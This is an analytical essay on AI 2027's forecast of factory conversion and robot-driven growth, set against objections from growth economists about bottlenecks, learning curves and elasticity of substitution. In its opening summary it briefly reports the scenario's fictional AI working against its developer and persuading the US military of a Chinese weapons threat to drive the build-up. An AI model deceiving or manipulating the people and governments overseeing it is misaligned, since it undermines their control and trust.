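# Could Industry Be Transformed in Months? Economists' Objections to AI 2027

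## What AI 2027 says about factories, robots and growth

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the future of artificial intelligence that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on 3 April 2025. Most of it takes place inside a fictional American AI company, but a few pages near the end deal with how quickly factories could change if machines much cleverer than people ran them. There, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe the United States and China raising production to a million new robots a month within a single year, 2028, while a new industrial economy that doubles in about a year grows beside the old one. Growth economists and people who study how technologies spread have general reasons to think this is far too fast, though few have written about the factory pages directly.

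*AI 2027* has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. In the web edition, they report running about 25 tabletop exercises and taking comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical AI work. They do not single out economists or manufacturing engineers, though some of the commenters may have been either.

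AI 2027 is meant as a forecast. The team calls it their best guess and says their goal is predictive accuracy. A story this detailed cannot all come true, and Lifland concedes this in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He says the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to hold. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that their medians (the dates they thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after) were somewhat later.

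In AI 2027, automating AI research leads to superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A company called OpenBrain builds systems that are good at AI research and uses them to develop their successors. In early 2026 these systems make OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than its staff could alone. In January 2027 they triple the pace, and by the autumn hundreds of thousands of copies of a model named Agent-4 are doing the research at many times human speed. OpenBrain then finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5, and superintelligence has in effect arrived by the end of 2027. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, starts again from a more transparent design, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028.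 Kokotajlo and colleagues think progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they depict.

### The race ending

In AI 2027, the factories begin as an arms programme. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's own AI systems make the matching case in Beijing. Both governments respond by creating networks of special economic zones, which are areas where a government suspends or relaxes its ordinary rules to attract industry. These zones go well beyond tax breaks and quick permits. AI 2027 says that in them "AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived".

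Soon Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the zones, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere move there for very high pay. Agent-5 manages these workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of how to build each factory. Some of the new capacity is used to make consumer goods and some to make weapons, but most is used to build more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million new robots a month. AI 2027 does not divide that figure between the two countries, and it seems to cover the American and Chinese zones together.

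Life outside the zones also changes fast, but the old rules still apply there. New medicines come out weekly and pass through the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, at a speed AI 2027 calls unprecedented "but still excruciatingly slow". The scenario assumes that two governments will lift regulation only in chosen places, and it puts the factories there. By late 2029 robots and factories have overcrowded the first zones, and governments around the world open more. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean.

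### The slowdown ending

In this ending, AI development slows only briefly, and the robots come sooner. In February 2028 OpenBrain has a model called Safer-3, which outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Both governments announce special economic zones, and new robot designs appear at superhuman speed. AI 2027 says the "bottleneck is physical", because somebody has to buy and assemble equipment, build machines and move them.

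OpenBrain's answer is to convert existing factories by refitting them to make a different product. American plants build about one million cars a month. If OpenBrain bought 10% of the car factories and converted them to make robots, it might be able to make 100,000 robots a month. In the story, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so a fraction of a percent of its shares would cover the purchase. The factories' owners expect huge profits and are keen to join in, and the government backs the plan.

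The estimate assumes that factories can make one robot for every car they used to make, so the tenth of the factories that made 100,000 cars will make 100,000 robots. This is a rough rule, and AI 2027 offers it only as something that "might" be possible. One robot per car could be too low, because a robot can be far smaller than a car and use much less metal, or too high, because a robot can need parts that no car plant or car supplier has ever made.

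In the same passage, AI 2027 projects that output will reach a million robots a month by mid-2028, ten times the previous figure and four or five months after OpenBrain starts buying factories. It gives no calculation for the increase. If factories made one robot in place of each car, a million a month would require the whole American car industry rather than a tenth of it. Other options, such as new plants, smaller machines or factories in other industries, could also raise output, but AI 2027 does not say how much each contributes.

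Part of the answer is that AI 2027 defines "robot" broadly. A footnote explains that the million is a total across all the new kinds, which the text lists as general-purpose humanoids (robots with roughly the shape and reach of a person), autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. A later note adds that many of the "robots" stay in one place and would be better described as new machine tools or laboratory equipment. This matters for comparisons with the real world, because a car plant that starts making self-driving cars has, on this definition, started making robots, and it may need only modest refitting to do so. AI 2027 does not claim that factories would make a million humanoids a month, which would be far more startling.

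By May 2028 the zones are operating, mostly as factories that make robots and industrial machinery. AI systems stay in phone contact with every supplier and watch each factory worker through a camera, explaining how to install the machinery. The new robots are at least as dexterous as people in most kinds of movement. There are still too few of them to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon has priority in getting them.

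### How sure the authors are

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion of assembly lines in their scenario is faster than any in history. They compare it with the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and estimate that their version is about five times as fast. They call this a reasonable guess for what a million superintelligences could do after allowing for bottlenecks, but add that they are "very uncertain". They also regard events after 2026 as much harder to predict, because their forecast up to then mostly extends measured trends, while from 2027 on AI is speeding up its own development.

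The dates in AI 2027's slowdown ending don't fully fit its explanation for the pace, which is that superintelligences direct the work from top to bottom. OpenBrain begins converting factories in February, under Safer-3, and superintelligence arrives only in April, with its successor, Safer-4. The first two months therefore depend on a system that is better than the experts at nearly everything but not yet superintelligent by the scenario's definition. Those two months are close to half the time between the first purchase and a million robots a month.

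AI 2027 also assumes, in a footnote, that by 2027 several technology companies, such as Tesla, will already have produced large fleets of robots and the facilities to make them. OpenBrain in 2028 is therefore expanding an existing robot industry with the help of converted car plants, and how much further it has to expand depends partly on how large that industry really is.

### A doubling time of about a year

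Beyond robot counts, AI 2027 makes a larger claim about growth, expressed as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. It estimates that the zone economy would double in about a year if it were self-sufficient. Because the zone can also trade with the human economy and strip it of useful equipment, its economy doubles faster than that. AI 2027 predicts that this help will be very large at first and fade as the robot economy outgrows what people can supply.

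For comparison, AI 2027 puts the doubling time of today's economy at about twenty years. A doubling time of *T* years means annual growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1, so these two figures and two others in AI 2027 convert as follows.

| Economy | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Modern human economy | about 20 years | about 3.5% |
| Fastest-developing countries, such as China at its peak | just under 10 years | a little over 7% |
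| Zone economy, if self-sufficient | about 1 year | 100% |
| Growth 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than today's | about 7.6 months | about 200% |

The last row comes from AI 2027's own summary, in which economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. That is a factor of about 32, which would shorten a doubling time of twenty years to a little under eight months. This fits the text, where trade brings the doubling time below a year. AI 2027 speculates that doubling might later take weeks or even less.

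"Doubling every year" refers to the output of the zones, not of a whole country. If the zones made up 1% of an economy and doubled in a year, they would add only one percentage point to that year's growth. National growth becomes dramatic only once the zones are a large part of the economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues do call GDP growth in 2028 "stratospheric" in both endings, but they don't give a number.

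Conversion matters so much to the scenario because the robot economy needs a large base to grow from. Two years of growth at the fastest rate in the table would multiply the robot economy about ninefold. To rival the human economy by early 2030, as the filled zones and built-over ocean suggest it does, it would need to start 2028 at roughly a ninth of the human economy's size. A handful of pilot plants would not grow that large in time. Taking over existing factories could supply the base, but a converted plant stops making what it made before, so conversion at first adds little to total capacity. Capacity grows afterwards, when robots build new factories that build more robots. Converting factories within months would not by itself show that the economy could double in a year, so the two claims need separate evidence.

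The AI 2027 team does not seem to have retreated on growth. Its next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, was published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. Even so, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes that slower world as one with "economic growth roughly doubling every year". This presumably refers to the size of the economy, not its growth rate.

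### Three questions about speed

The team has revised its dates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. They also calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario, if an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, is right.

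In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees with the direction of the change in date but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%. Resolving that disagreement would not settle the scenario's claims about factories. Its robots arrive in 2028, so nobody can check that forecast yet, and a good record of predicting AI progress is weak evidence that a forecast about assembly lines is right.

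It helps to keep three questions apart:

- How fast does AI improve? This depends on research, computing power and data.
- How fast do firms adopt it? This is a matter of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions after somebody has invented it. A hospital with access to a brilliant AI system still has to decide to trust it, reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators.
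- How fast does physical capacity grow? This depends on buildings, machine tools, mines and power plants, and on how long it takes to make more of them.

The dispute over AI 2027's account of factories is about adoption and physical capacity. If superintelligence arrived in 2034 instead of 2027, the industrial build-up would start later, perhaps with more robots already at work, but whether it could be completed in months would be just as uncertain. The scenario's special economic zones mostly address the adoption problem, since a single planner with new plants and few rules doesn't have to persuade thousands of cautious firms. The planner would still need machine tools, which would have to be manufactured.

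## The case for restructuring industry in about a year

People who defend AI 2027's pace accept that machine tools take time to make. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo said he expected lobbying, regulation and slow human learning to hold the build-up back "enormously". He said this is why it takes a whole year in the scenario. He argues that a superhuman manager with money, factories and government backing could work through those delays far faster than people ever have.

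### Superintelligence arrives in an ordinary economy

The argument depends on the order in which things happen. Alexander explains the order in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that gives his own views and not necessarily the team's. He writes that forecasters who expect slow change have two kinds of bottleneck in mind. Shortages of computing power and similar limits hold back AI itself, while building times and regulations hold back automation. If both matter, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the gains to improve a little more, so the whole process takes decades.

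AI 2027 argues that the supply of chips need not limit progress in AI itself, because better researchers get more out of the same chips. Alexander attributes about half of AI's scaling since 2020 to such gains. Sceptics answer that researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce them. The AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. By compounding many such gains, the team forecasts superintelligence in roughly a year.

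By the time full superintelligence arrives, the outside world has hardly changed. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their own research before they automate, say, legal work, so most people are still doing their jobs in the usual way. Alexander thinks the companies may not even release many new models before then. Because weaker AI has not already improved the economy, superintelligence has many easy improvements left to make. It also starts with only the robots, suppliers and power stations that people have built up by then.

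### Money, factories and governments

Alexander thinks raising the money is the easy part, because anyone would invest in a superintelligence if they could. Kokotajlo says investors who balk at spending a trillion dollars on data centres may risk $100 billion, and will put up the trillion if that pays off. A company that had built superintelligence would have repaid its backers many times over, and they would be eager to fund its robots. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose Dwarkesh Podcast interview is linked in AI 2027, reasons that a $50,000 robot working around the clock could do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year, and so cover its price in months.

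Alexander points out that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American carmakers combined, excluding Tesla, and says it could buy Ford tomorrow if it wanted to. That is a good reason to think the price of car plants would not stop an AI company from buying them. But the buyer would get the buildings, presses and staff without the separate firms that make most of the parts.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, raised a different worry. She said companies could do far more to increase their computing power, but they hold back because it isn't their top priority or isn't worth the cost. Likewise, converting every car factory might be possible, but nobody might choose to do it. Kokotajlo responded by pointing to rivalry with China. He argued that if one country builds a self-expanding robot industry and the other doesn't, the second will lose wars, and he expects the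 AI systems to explain this to any leader who doesn't see it.

Alexander illustrates the same point with a hypothetical in which full automation gives a country growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation gives 25%. He thinks a government facing that choice could not safely delay by more than a year or so. If the two economies started at the same size, the fully automated one would be about 73% larger after three years.

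The one-year figure depends heavily on a political premise about how two governments will behave, as Alexander acknowledges. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that without an arms race he would expect something closer to the economist Tyler Cowen's view, in which brilliant AI systems wait in their data centres for permission to act. Kokotajlo also grants that international regulation could slow the build-up, though he doesn't expect any.

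### Workers as hands for an AI manager

Before there are many robots, people have to build them. Shulman proposes that people do the physical work while AI does the thinking. Even in an advanced factory, he argues, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to do next. If physical movement is about 10% of the work and AI took over the rest, a rich country could supply roughly ten times as much manual labour with the same workforce.

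An untrained worker would wear a smartphone on a headset, and the AI would see what the worker sees and coach each movement. Billions of smartphones already exist, so the equipment is not a constraint. Shulman expects the largest gains in places with plenty of low-paid labour and few skilled people. He says bringing typical workers everywhere closer to rich-country productivity might raise output five or ten times, on a "naive view" that ignores the time needed to build new tools for them. That omission matters a lot to whether industry can change in a year.

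Kokotajlo gives the same account to 80,000 Hours, calling the coached worker a "moist robot". Alexander is more interested in supervision. He thinks SpaceX outpaced NASA partly because Elon Musk badgered his staff about individual parts, and that the company was limited by the hours in Musk's day. If a rocket's supply chain has 10,000 parts, a separate copy of a superintelligence could supervise each one full-time.

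The idea that AI could direct human workers is one of the stronger parts of the case because it explains who does the work in the first few months. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Lee about when AI could keep itself going without people, which is a broader question than AI 2027's factories. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist and well-known sceptic of fast automation, accepts much of the idea. He thinks AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But he doubts that people would put up with it, and he thinks it would take tens of millions of them because the jobs are scattered. A mine in Chile, for example, needs workers in Chile. AI 2027 avoids some of this problem by having workers paid extremely well to move to the zones, but the zones still need materials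 from outside.

Lee also doubts that the coach would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge was never written down. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, replies that companies would already have trained AI on such knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that a very capable learner would recover it by trial and error. Neither can point to a test. Shulman's 10% is also a supposition, and he cites no trial in which coached novices built a factory.

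### Todd's estimate

Most of the arithmetic behind the robot numbers comes from Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a short post that Alexander recommends for its calculations. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours but wrote the post in a personal capacity. He gives order-of-magnitude estimates and asks readers who know about manufacturing how feasible they are.

Todd starts with humanoid robots that cost about $100,000 each and an industry that makes perhaps 10,000 a year. Manufacturing costs often fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. For solar power the fall was about 20% per doubling, and Todd borrows that figure. Multiplying production by a thousand takes about ten doublings, so the price becomes:

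$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700

That is roughly what it costs to make a car. The result depends heavily on the 20%, which Todd chose as a middle value from a range of 5% to 40% in other industries. Ten doublings would leave the price near $60,000 at 5% and about $600 at 40%.

He then allows for a further fall in price, because a humanoid uses only about a tenth of the materials in a car and so might eventually cost $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. The learning curve alone would bring the price to about $2,500, since going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes nearly 17 doublings and each cuts the price by 20%.

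To get an hourly cost, Todd assumes that a robot works day and night for three years, or about 26,000 hours, and that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year.

| Cost per hour | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 38 cents | 8 cents |
| Maintenance | 38 cents | 8 cents |
| Electricity (0.3 kW at 10 cents per kWh) | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Running the AI, after six years of falling costs | about 1 cent | about 1 cent |
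| Total | about 80 cents | about 20 cents |

The maintenance figure is a guess, but a large error wouldn't matter much. Tripling it would raise the cost of the $10,000 robot to about $1.60 an hour, still far below a wage in a rich country. The cost of running the AI matters more at the start. Todd puts it at up to $10 an hour, based on the price of OpenAI's o1 model, and assumes it falls threefold a year until it is negligible after six years. The transformation in AI 2027 takes less time than that, although AI research in the scenario also moves much faster than Todd assumes.

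Todd thinks demand at these costs could quickly reach a billion robots a year if robots can replace people in physical jobs. He expects clumsy robots to sell less well. Some institutions would also insist that robots perform better than humans, and a public backlash could keep robots out of many kinds of work.

Todd estimates supply by weight, as Shulman had done. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If converted factories could produce half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion. He thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. The weight calculation doesn't estimate how long conversion would take, so the five-year figure rests on a loose comparison with the same wartime conversion that AI 2027 uses.

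AI 2027 doesn't explain its figure of a million robots a month, but Todd's method may. A tenth of American car production is about 100,000 cars a month, which weigh 150 million kg. Half that weight would make about 940,000 robots of 80 kg each, close to the scenario's million. Kokotajlo and colleagues may have reached their figure some other way, but if weight is the right measure, a tenth of the car factories would be enough to produce that many robots.

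Weight could easily be the wrong measure. A commenter on Todd's post, who gave no credentials, argued that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on surrounding suppliers that fill whole regions, and the commenter thought a humanoid's joints had more in common with medical robots or chip-making equipment than with a car. The commenter guessed that getting from the laboratory to mass production would take twenty years. Todd also warns that a single component, such as a particular sensor, could hold everything up.

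By Todd's numbers, a robot industry that doubled its output every year without converting car factories would need 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. At 30% a year, a rate he says many large companies have sustained, it would need about 44 years. Todd guesses that superintelligence could speed up the process by two to ten times. That would shorten the five-year conversion to between six months and two and a half years, a range that includes AI 2027's one year, and the 17-year path to between about two and eight and a half years.

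### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo answered Todd in a public comment that considers a world run by people separately from one with superintelligence. For the first, he imagined a repeat of the Second World War in which everyone believed humanoid robots were the key to victory. After a brief look at the data, he thought combat aircraft production had risen about tenfold in one or two years early in the war, then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that robot production might rise tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

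His own reading of the war doesn't support growth this fast. If production rose tenfold once and then doubled annually, reaching a billion would take about fifteen years. Todd agreed with him overall but replied that tenfold growth for five years sounded like a lot and that wartime industry hadn't quite managed it.

Kokotajlo imagined a superintelligent AI that studies two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Ford, along with the blueprints of existing robots. Within a week it produces a plan for refitting factories. People and machines carry out the plan in six months, and production reaches about a million robots a year. Overall, he guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, and he found it easier to imagine this happening faster than slower. Todd thought a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence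 sounded plausible.

Kokotajlo describes how production might rise a hundredfold in the first six months, but not how it would rise another thousandfold in the next six. The published scenario's figure is much lower. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, a little over 1% of the figure in his comment, and that total includes robots of every kind.

### How much faster than wartime?

Both versions of the forecast take the fastest industrial change on record and multiply its speed. Kokotajlo explained his multiplier of about five to 80,000 Hours. He argued that human ability does not seem to be close to a ceiling, because the best people at building up an industry seem much better than the good ones, who are noticeably better than the average. He reasoned that if Musk can work twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk,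 and so at least four times as fast as the others. Kokotajlo's guess was "maybe" five. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention a report that Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, which they take "with a massive grain of salt".

The fastest industrial conversion the AI 2027 team could find was Ford's bomber programme at Willow Run, which took three years from the decision to producing a bomber an hour. In an interview with Patel, Alexander called it a comedy of errors. He thought that without the errors, and with a government in a hurry, superintelligences might do it in one year, a multiplier of three. A multiplier of five would cut the time to about seven months. Nobody has measured either multiplier, and the five-month difference is large in a scenario measured in months.

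Patel objected that bombers must have been much simpler than humanoid robots. Alexander answered that bomber factories were also simpler than modern car factories. This reply is fair only if factories have become easier to convert about as fast as products have become harder to make, and neither man offered evidence on that.

When Rodriguez suggested that regulatory changes should lengthen Kokotajlo's estimate, Kokotajlo said the wartime record already included such delays, and people had overcome them. His general answer to people who list obstacles is that the multiplier already covers them if superintelligence overcomes obstacles faster than people do. To change his mind, a critic would have to name a particular bottleneck that intelligence can't overcome. Kokotajlo had looked into several minerals that critics proposed and found that none came close to being such a bottleneck, though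 he couldn't remember which minerals they were.

The answer works better against vague talk of friction than against specific kinds of delay, because it applies a single multiplier to all of them. Better managers could have avoided many of the mistakes at Willow Run, but they could not have made concrete cure five times as fast or gotten five times as much out of a machine tool that was already running day and night.

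Patel's main doubt was whether intelligence could replace learning by doing. He said that inventors built steam engines before anybody had a theory of thermodynamics, and that deep learning became practical only after the games industry had paid for the chips it needed. A million superintelligences asked to cure cancer in the 1960s might have had to work through forty years of chip-making first. Kokotajlo agreed that AI would have to learn by doing, but he expected it to learn faster because there would be about a million copies, each thinking 50 to 100 times as fast as a person and learning more from every experiment.

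He then asked Patel to suppose that superintelligence existed in early 2028 and the president was keen to use it, and to estimate when a robot economy could carry on without people. Patel said he would need to sit down with the numbers, but maybe 2040. Kokotajlo said they agreed on the core model and disagreed over whether it would take ten years or one. That is a generous reading of a guess Patel made on the spot, but both do expect trial and error and differ over how long it takes.

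### What the case takes for granted

Alexander helped to publish the one-year figure, but in Astral Codex Ten he says he is sceptical of it, both before and after presenting the argument. He accepts the three-year wartime conversion as a comparison but doubts the step from three years to one. He also says he has only "vague heuristics" to set against the work of Kokotajlo and the other forecasters. He told Patel there was about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario, and that the pace was Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median. The 20% covers the whole scenario, not just the factories.

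Todd's figures for car production and robot weight are fairly solid, and his learning rate at least draws on the history of other industries. The speed-up from superintelligence is a guess. He also assumes the robots will be good enough to be worth making, and the rest of the calculation depends on this. Todd says today's robots barely have the dexterity of a toddler, and his timeline starts only once their software and hardware have improved enough for many physical jobs. He counts his doublings from 10,000 robots a year, but those robots can't yet do these jobs.

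Another commenter in the discussion with Kokotajlo asked whether it might take people a decade or more just to reach 10,000 *sufficiently good* robots a year. Kokotajlo, who said he was not an expert, replied that software seemed to be the main obstacle and that somebody had probably already built a hand as dexterous as a person's, if only as a very expensive prototype. He thought the first useful robots could be slow, stay plugged into the wall and wear out within a year. If he is right that software is the main obstacle, a superintelligence could supply it at once.

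Cotra also suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee disagrees. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to a fragile object, and he doesn't think current robots come near that. He worries even more about durability, since few firms would buy a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Once a prototype can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots are in use. If superintelligence sped that up fivefold, it would take two to four years, though AI 2027 needs far fewer humanoids than that in 2028.

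## Why growth economists expect unautomated tasks to limit output

Even if Kokotajlo is right that factories can soon make millions of capable robots cheaply, many growth economists think that how much more the whole economy could produce would depend mostly on the work that AI and robots can't do yet. They call such work a weak link, meaning an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output.

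The idea owes a lot to the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 O-ring model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses the example of a car. Some of its parts could probably handle 300 miles per hour, but the car can only go as fast as the other parts allow.

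### A worked example

Economists often express this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For an economy with two kinds of task, it is:

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each kind of task that get done, and a₁ and a₂ are weights that add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

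1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂

If two tasks have equal weights and one unit of each is done, output is 1 and each task accounts for half of all costs. If AI then makes the first task free and unlimited, the term a₁/Y₁ shrinks to zero, leaving 1/Y = 1/2, so output only doubles. If the first task had accounted for a fifth of costs, 1/Y would be 4/5 and output would rise by a quarter.

Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) show more generally, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, that when tasks with a share *s* of costs become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to several cases.

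| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The second row is roughly Jones and Tonetti's estimate for all cognitive work. About two thirds of American GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of that pays for work that can be done remotely on a computer. With their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Software accounts for only about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would add at most 2% if σ is no higher than 0.5.

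If σ is above 1, there are no weak links. At σ = 2, for example, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is positive, so an unlimited amount of one task makes total output unlimited, however little of the other task gets done. Total output is also unlimited when σ is exactly 1. The weak-link argument therefore requires σ to be below 1, and it weakens quickly as σ approaches 1.

Nobody has measured σ across tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour. A review of those studies put the average at 0.3, while two more recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits, because they include changes in which tasks firms automate. They also point to spending on computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computing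 fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect such a fall if the elasticity were below 1, because the share of income spent on something then shrinks as it becomes more abundant.

The simple calculation understates the gains because it keeps everybody in their old job. If all costs in the first example were wages, the people whose tasks became free could move to the other half of the economy. If they were as good at the work as the people already there, that half would double its output too, and total output would rise fourfold. AI 2027 relies on a similar shift, in which people who have lost their jobs move to the zones to build factories. Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move between tasks.

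The set of automated tasks can also keep growing, and then most of the gain comes late. With σ at 0.5, automating half the economy by cost doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. If no task requires people, human labour stops limiting output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, likewise argue that unautomated tasks delay growth of around 30% a year or more until the last of them are automated, but don't prevent it.

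### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Jones and Tonetti measure how automation worked in the past, then project it forward. They make a general argument that doesn't refer to AI 2027. In their model, firms move a task from people to machines once machines can do it more cheaply. The switch itself brings almost no gain, because at that moment the two cost the same. The benefit comes afterwards, as machines keep getting better while people improve slowly. In every sector they studied, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least three percentage points a year faster than people's.

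They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Income per person kept growing at about 2% a year over that period, with no lasting acceleration. This is perhaps the hardest fact to explain for anyone who expects automation to make growth take off.

The evidence for these shares is weak. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in different decades. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

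To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Some of the economy's output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines. The machines then take over more tasks, including some in research, and output rises again. Jones and Tonetti run this loop at two speeds. In the slower case, the past pattern for private business as a whole continues. In the faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry.

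| | AI continues past automation | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2040, against the old trend | about 3% higher | about 2.4 times as high |
| Income per person by 2060, against the old trend | 13% higher | infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

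No economy can have infinite income, so the last entry marks the point where the model stops being useful. The two figures for 2040 are approximate readings from a graph.

Growth speeds up from the start in both versions, but it takes a very long time to become dramatic in the slower one. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The slower version gives almost the same path for the next 75 years in all three cases. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, reports that full automation leads to infinite income only after about two centuries.

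The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. An earlier draft put the gain by 2040 at 4%. In the faster scenario, growth in 2040 rose from nearly 10% to 13% in Jones (2026), a set of slides titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. None of these revisions brings the figures close to the growth in AI 2027.

### Where the argument came from

Jones had worked on the problem before, in a paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones that first circulated in 2017. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation and found that growth could in principle become explosive if machines took over the production of both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises them as finding that, in practice, the sectors that are hard to improve limit growth. The three economists set the rate of automation in their model themselves. Jones and Tonetti's main additions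 are to make automation depend on research and to fit the model to data.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, had already asked in a 2015 paper what signs would appear if the economy were nearing a singularity, a point after which growth keeps accelerating. He also thought the central question was how easily information could replace other inputs. He tested, among other things, whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether capital's share of income was rising, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

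The tests are less useful against AI 2027 than they might seem, partly because Nordhaus's data are old. They are also designed to detect gradual change in the economy as computing takes over. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in a largely unchanged economy, so the tests could stay negative until shortly before the factories began to convert.

### Cowen and the Baumol effect

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion with hardly any mathematics in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025), a general argument published two months before AI 2027. He begins with the Baumol effect, the growing share of spending that goes to sectors whose productivity rises slowly. A nurse can't look after many more patients than nurses could a generation ago, but a hospital has to raise her pay to stop her from leaving for a more productive industry.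 Hospital care therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods and takes up a larger share of spending.

The two-task economy shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose σ is still 0.5 and robots double the output of one half of the economy every year, while the other half grows by 1%. Total output grows by 34% in the first year but only 4% in the fifth, when the slow half accounts for 97% of spending. By the tenth year, total growth is about 1%, though the robot half is still doubling. Half the economy is also a generous starting share for robots. If they began with a tenth of costs, total growth in the first year would be about 6%.

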